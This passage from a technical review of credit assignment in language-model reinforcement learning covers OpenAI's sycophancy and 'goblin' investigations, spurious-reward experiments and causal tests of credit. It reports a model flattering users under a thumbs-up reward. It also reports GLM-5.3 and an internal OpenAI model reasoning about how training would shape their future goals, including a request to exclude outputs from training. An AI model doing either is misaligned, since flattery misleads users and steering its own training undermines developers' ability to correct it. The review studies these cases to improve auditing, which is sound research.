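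*SparseRM* (2025) builds its reward from features inside a language model instead of human ratings. In a test of truthfulness, the most prominent features had labels such as "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". Plausible labels are weaker evidence than Movva and colleagues' prediction test, because a feature may also respond to things its label leaves out.

### OpenAI's two investigations

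On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that this and the update's other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

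OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. The account does not mention a run that left out only the thumbs ratings. Even that run might not have settled the matter, because if any two of the three changes were enough to cause sycophancy, removing just one would have had no effect and each would have seemed harmless. Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight training runs.

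The tests before release also missed the problem. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its general evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. A preference for agreeable answers could affect both the thumbs ratings used in training and the user tests used to approve the model, so the user tests were a poor check on the ratings.

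A year later, OpenAI traced a smaller behaviour much more precisely. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The first clue to the cause was that users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as common per response for these users as for everyone else.

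The personality's instructions or the kind of user who chose it could have caused this. OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning outputs for the same problem that did and did not contain the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for a nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher.

A simplified model of training shows why this gap matters. Suppose each update multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\eta R}$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a share $q$ of the responses have a trait, a small update changes that share by about

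$$\eta\,q(1-q)\,\big(\bar R_{\text{with}}-\bar R_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the last factor is the difference in average reward between responses with and without the trait. For the same reward gap, a trait found in 20% of responses grows about 16 times as fast as one found in 1%. A verbal habit can therefore spread unnoticed for a long time before it becomes obvious. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

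The habit also spread beyond the prompts that earned the reward, which the simplified model cannot explain. OpenAI found that creature mentions rose during training by almost the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. It also found many creature words in the data for later supervised training, which can include the model's own outputs. A reward applied in one setting could therefore influence how later models behave in others.

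The evidence is much stronger than in the sycophancy case, but it doesn't include a training run without the suspected reward. OpenAI both removed that reward and filtered the creature words from the training data, so even a later decline would not show which change caused it. Mentions of goblins became rarer when the company retired the Nerdy personality, but this also removed the instructions that encouraged the style. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and mentions of goblins became more common again.

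### What a developer would need to keep

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had the text of training outputs, a separate score from the Nerdy reward, measurements from different points in training, a searchable set of supervised data, and usage figures for each personality. If it had kept only total rewards, it could have seen that some outputs with goblins scored well, but not which reward was responsible. The logs from Nautiyal's experiment contained only hashes of the responses, which identify a text but cannot reproduce it, so the analysis of individual responses had to use newly generated ones.

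To let someone else check such a claim, a developer would need to keep at least:

- the prompt and full text of every sampled response, with its group and the version of the policy that wrote it
- each reward before weighting and normalisation, along with the weights and final advantages
- the reward models, judge instructions and rubrics in use at the time
- preference labels, with the instructions to annotators and a code for each annotator
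- saved models from several points in training, and enough of the code and settings to repeat part of a run
- the origin of later training data, especially text written by earlier models
- the changes in each release, the test results, and any objections that the developer overruled

Storing the text takes little space. A run of 1,000 updates, each with 1,024 responses of 10,000 tokens, produces about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 40 gigabytes at four bytes per token. Gradients take far more. Min and colleagues estimate that storing one gradient for each of 100,000 examples would take up to 16 terabytes, even for a reward model with relatively few trainable weights. It therefore makes sense to keep the text and saved models and recompute gradients when needed.

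OpenAI investigated both of its cases itself and chose what to publish. Records support accountability only if an auditor or regulator can also examine them.

### When the answer does not reveal the reason

Even complete records of answers and rewards can fail to show what training strengthened. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned, without prompting, about how training might reinforce its actions. In some cases it considered that a misaligned action could make similar actions more likely later, and weighed this in its decision. OpenAI has described similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning, including requests to exclude an output from training.

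Suppose two responses in a group give the same honest answer. In one, the model reasons that the answer is true. In the other, it reasons that an honest answer will keep training from changing its goals. A verifier that checks only the answer gives both the same reward, and GRPO gives them the same advantage, so training reinforces both lines of reasoning. Someone who audited only the answers would conclude that the reward had strengthened honesty.

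In the examples that Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it believed its developers wanted. The examples came from evaluations after training, so they don't show how the behaviour arose. Højmark and Newman suspect that it grew out of reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning, and they recommend searching the responses sampled in training for such reasoning. The search requires developers to keep the model's reasoning as well as its answers, and it can find only reasons that the model writes down.

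## How can a claim about credit be checked?

Most papers on credit assignment support a new method by reporting that it raised benchmark scores. A higher score shows that the training run worked better, but better credit may not be the reason. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from rewards that contained no information about which answers were right.

### Gains from random rewards

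Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual verifier with progressively worse rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. After 300 updates, it had gained:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
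| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, although they contain no information about which responses or steps are better. A researcher who tried a useless credit rule on this model and compared the result only with the untrained model would have reported a success. The same rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. They also helped Qwen much less on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models. On that test, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

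Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share containing code to as much as 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

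They argue that random rewards strengthen a habit because clipping favours tokens that are already likely. A random reward is as likely to give a response positive credit as negative, so without clipping the average gradient is zero. Clipping blocks further positive credit for a token whose probability has risen past an upper limit, but negative credit can still lower it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. With a clipping range of 0.2, its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks its positive credit, whereas a token that starts at 0.10 can pass its limit of 0.12.

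### Do the explanations hold up?

Wu and colleagues think the main cause is memorised test questions. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released later, Qwen reproduced none. They then trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random ones gave no reliable gain. The comparison is slightly uneven because the correct reward depended on how close the answer was, while the random reward was either 0 or 1. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence by locating middle layers in a Qwen model that trigger the retrieval of memorised solutions.

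Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template lowered the untrained model's score, and that training largely brought the score up to what the model could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised ones. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given better prompts.

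Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose when they turned it off. Shao and colleagues saw no comparable rise in their main runs without clipping, but they also found that such runs could improve or deteriorate by chance. Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This argument is weaker, because under random rewards the unclipped part averages out, while a small correction in a constant direction accumulates.

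They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If $n_c$ of $G$ responses are correct, the average loss of credit for the correct ones is

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

which is 4 when 8 of 16 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this is all the credit that those responses would have received from a perfect verifier (before division by the standard deviation). The formula explains why a strong model has less to lose, not why it improves.

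The cleanest experiment holds the credit fixed and changes the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on curated data. Both learned from the same stored responses to synthetic arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards. When trained on responses written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points and the later one 4.5. When trained on responses written by the later version, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. Results varied widely between the 16 runs in each group, and one run of the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%.

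Memorised test questions can't fully explain gains on synthetic problems. Two models learned different amounts from identical credit, so something other than credit must account for the difference. How much a model improves depends heavily on what it could almost do beforehand. Gupta and Joshi still consider the cause of the original gains an open question. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control.

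### Correct answers that the model guessed

Even an accurate verifier rewards lucky guesses. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) calls the credit for such guesses a spurious advantage. Suppose a model works out the answer to a four-option question 10% of the time and otherwise picks an option at random. Its success rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 32.5%, so 69% of its correct answers are guesses. GRPO gives these guesses the same credit as the answers the model worked out.

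Over many samples, guessing gets negative credit because a guess succeeds 25% of the time, below the average of 32.5%. Lucky guesses add noise. Training favours guessing only when the model's attempts to reason succeed less often than chance, which can happen on hard questions.

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem extends to mathematics with open answers, because 55.95% of the problems in one common training set have answers from a limited range. But that range includes every whole number from −100 to 100, and weighting their estimated guess rates by the size of each category gives an overall rate of only about 1.5%. Choosing at random among the ten most common answers would be right about 2.1% of the time, not 20.6% as they state. The 20.6% is the share of problems whose answer is one of the ten.

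Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct response a fixed credit $c$ and every incorrect one $-c\,n^+/n^-$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses in the group. With two correct responses out of eight and $c=1$, the credits are +1 and −0.33, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. The ratio is three to one in both cases, so SignBalance differs from GRPO only in how much weight it gives each prompt. A correct guess and a correct, reasoned answer in the same group still get equal credit. By Davis and Recht's formula, a prompt with success rate $p$ has weight $c/(1-p)$ when the group is very large. With $c=1$, the weight is 1.1 at a success rate of 10% and 10 at 90%.

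A 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics tests when trained with SignBalance and 34.2% when trained with GRPO. With SignBalance, it scored 6.3 points higher on multiple-choice SAT questions but 3.0 points lower on MATH-500. These results suggest that giving easy prompts more weight helped this model, but they don't show that it guessed less. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured the growth in reasoning ability. Shuffling the four options and asking again would be a direct check for guessing, since a random guesser would be right both times in only one case out of 16.

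### Credit as the effect of a choice

To check whether credit went to the right step, researchers need a definition of the right amount. Zhang's causal definition, written out for a unit $u$ such as a token, step or tool call, is

$$\Delta_u=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{u\leftarrow a})-R(\tau^{u\leftarrow a'})\;\big|\;z_u\text{ restored},\;a'\sim q_u,\;\rho\big]$$

Here $a$ is the actual choice, $a'$ is the alternative drawn from a stated distribution $q_u$, and $z_u$ is the restored state from which both continue. The shared rules $\rho$ cover the policy, the length limit and the verifier. If an experiment meets these conditions, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the credit.

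A claim about credit has to state the alternative that a step is compared with, because the credit depends on it. The sign error's credit of −0.3 is relative to what the policy usually writes at that point. If correct algebra would lead to success 60% of the time, compared with 20% after the error, the error's credit relative to correct algebra is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Credit also depends on the rules for continuing the response, since a stronger model might recover from the error almost every time.

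Zhang gives an example in which no amount of recorded data reveals even the sign of the credit. A hidden coin determines the agent's action, and the reward is always 1. The last two columns show what the other action would have earned in two possible worlds:

| Coin | Action taken | Reward | Other action, world A | Other action, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

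In world A, choosing action 1 instead of action 0 changes the reward by 0 when the coin is 0 and by +1 when it is 1, so the average effect is +1/2. In world B, the changes are −1 and 0, so the average effect is −1/2. The logs from the two worlds are identical. Recording the coin would not distinguish them, because the agent always takes the same action for a given coin value. Telling the worlds apart requires restoring the state and trying the other action.

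Ordinary sampling from a language model avoids most of this problem. The software draws each token at random, using probabilities that depend only on the text the model has seen. The choice of token therefore works like a randomised experiment among responses whose text is identical before that token. The problem returns when logs omit something the agent saw, such as a retrieved memory or the full history before compaction.

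### Four tiers of evidence

Zhang sorts claims about credit into four tiers. The examples here apply the tiers to methods that appear elsewhere in the literature:

| Tier | Basis for the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restored intervention | New runs from the same state with different actions | ProVer's continuations in a restored environment |
| Observational | Logged actions from matching states | GiGPO's comparisons, if the recorded state captures everything relevant |
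| Model-relative | A model's calculation of what a change would do | Blanking out a token, or influence functions |
| Predictive | A score that forecasts success or judges quality | Critics, process reward models and AI judges |

Observational evidence supports a causal claim only under two assumptions. Among cases in the same recorded state, the choice of action must not depend on anything else that affects the outcome, and each action must occur often enough to compare. The tiers limit only what a researcher may claim about causes, and methods in any tier can improve training.

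To make such claims easier to check, Zhang proposes a short form called the CA-ID Card. An entry for the sign error might read:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Unit and comparison | The step with the error, compared with the policy's usual next step |
| State | The prompt, all earlier text and the model's saved internal state |
| Source of the evidence | New continuations from the restored state |
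| Continuation rules | The same policy, sampling settings, length limit and verifier for both |
| Support and uncertainty | 200 continuations from each point; effect −0.30, with a 95% interval of about ±0.09 |
| Use in training | Added to the advantages of that step's tokens only |

Each field of the card comes with a control that could prove the claim wrong. For the estimate in this example, the claim fails if the effect has the wrong sign or does not meet a threshold set in advance. Zhang notes that filling in the card does not guarantee that the evidence can identify a cause.

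### Does feeding text back restore the state?

VinePPO and similar methods return to an intermediate point in a response by giving the model the earlier text again. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache. Processing the same text again in one pass, or alongside different requests, changes the order in which numbers are added. Computers round as they add, so the new cache differs slightly from the original, and the model can choose a different token when two are almost equally likely.

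Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how credit estimates on grade-school mathematics problems change when text is fed back into the model instead of continued from the original cache. At points where the model's two most probable tokens had similar probabilities, he estimated the credit for the chosen token by comparing continuations from both. He made this estimate twice from the original cache, the second time as a control, and once after feeding the text back in, using the same random seeds each time. In the main test, with four continuations per token, the sign of the credit (positive, negative or zero) differed from the first estimate in 15.1% of cases for the control and 33.8% for the re-fed text.

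Most of these changes were to or from zero. Credit switched between positive and negative in only 3.9% of cases with re-fed text and 1.1% in the control. The errors averaged out to about zero, so methods that average over many tokens, as VinePPO does, are largely unaffected. The errors matter more for methods that pick out a few "critical" tokens. When Matteson selected the tokens with the largest credits, the re-fed and original selections shared 68% of their combined tokens, compared with 84% for the control.

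Four continuations are a small sample. If each has a 50% chance of success, the difference in success rate between two sets of four has a standard deviation of 0.35 from sampling alone. Ranking individual tokens requires more continuations and a more exact replay.

Matteson found a fix in one configuration. All three estimates were identical when the software performed each calculation in the same order regardless of what else was in the batch. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) reports another fix, rebuilding the cache one token at a time, as in normal generation. This reproduced the live cache and continuation exactly in all 12 direct tests. Matteson's study covers one type of task and one inference program, and he discloses that he develops a tool for saving model states.

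### What do papers report?

Zhang's survey audits 42 papers, recording which baseline each paper used, whether the methods had equal budgets, and whether an ablation isolated the credit component. It also covers uncertainty, extra computation and how researchers replayed earlier states. Readers need these details to interpret a reported gain. For example, VinePPO's comparison with GRPO did not count VinePPO's extra continuations.

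The audit also classifies the difficulties each method tries to address. Of the 42 papers, 32 have methods that respond to intermediate steps whose correctness is hard to check, and 19 have methods that respond to limits on replaying a state. For hard-to-check steps, Zhang's minimum control is to compare the judge's or critic's scores with the results of real interventions or continuations.

Two researchers classified the papers independently and agreed on 88.5% of the labels for these difficulties. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.54 to 0.91 across the difficulties. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so the counts do not describe the whole field. The survey's single author describes it as a structured survey, not a systematic review.

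Its summaries of individual methods are also secondhand and sometimes wrong. It describes RED as training a small probe on a reward model's internal states, but RED compares the reward model's scores before and after each token. It also gives VinePPO's advantage as the final reward minus the value before a token, but VinePPO uses the change in value across a step. The original papers are a safer guide for implementing these methods.

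### A test that separates credit from computation

Suppose a new method samples extra continuations to estimate the credit of each step. To find out whether better credit explains its gains, a researcher could compare four kinds of training run:

| Run | Use of the extra computation | Credit within a response |
|---|---|---|
| Larger GRPO | More responses or more prompts | Uniform |
| New method | Continuations from each step | As estimated |
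| Shuffled credit | The same kind of continuations | The estimated values, reassigned at random among steps of similar length |
| Random reward | The same kind of continuations | Estimated from coin tosses instead of correct answers |

All runs should start from the same model and use the same prompt pool and total processor time, including time spent on continuations, critics and judges. The researcher should tune each method equally, repeat it with at least five random seeds on two model families, and test it on problems newer than the models. Before training, the researcher should also set the smallest gain that would count, perhaps 2 percentage points.

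If the new method beats both larger GRPO and shuffled credit, assigning credit to particular steps probably helped. It has to beat both because shuffled credit may do worse than uniform credit just by adding noise. If it beats shuffled credit but only ties with larger GRPO, its credit contains useful information, but using the computation for ordinary samples would have worked as well. If it ties with shuffled credit and both beat larger GRPO, the benefit comes from something other than which steps received credit. A large gain in the random-reward run would mean the model improves on these tests without useful feedback, so another model or benchmark is needed.

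The researcher should also check the credits themselves. They could choose 100 steps at random from different stages of training, restore the exact state before and after each one, and sample 200 new continuations from each state with the policy from that stage. These 40,000 continuations would measure each step's effect with a standard error of at most 0.05. If the method's credits usually have the same sign as the measured effects and rank the steps in a similar order, that is direct evidence that the method credits the right steps. Otherwise, the method may still train better models, but the researcher should not describe its scores as the causal contribution of each step.
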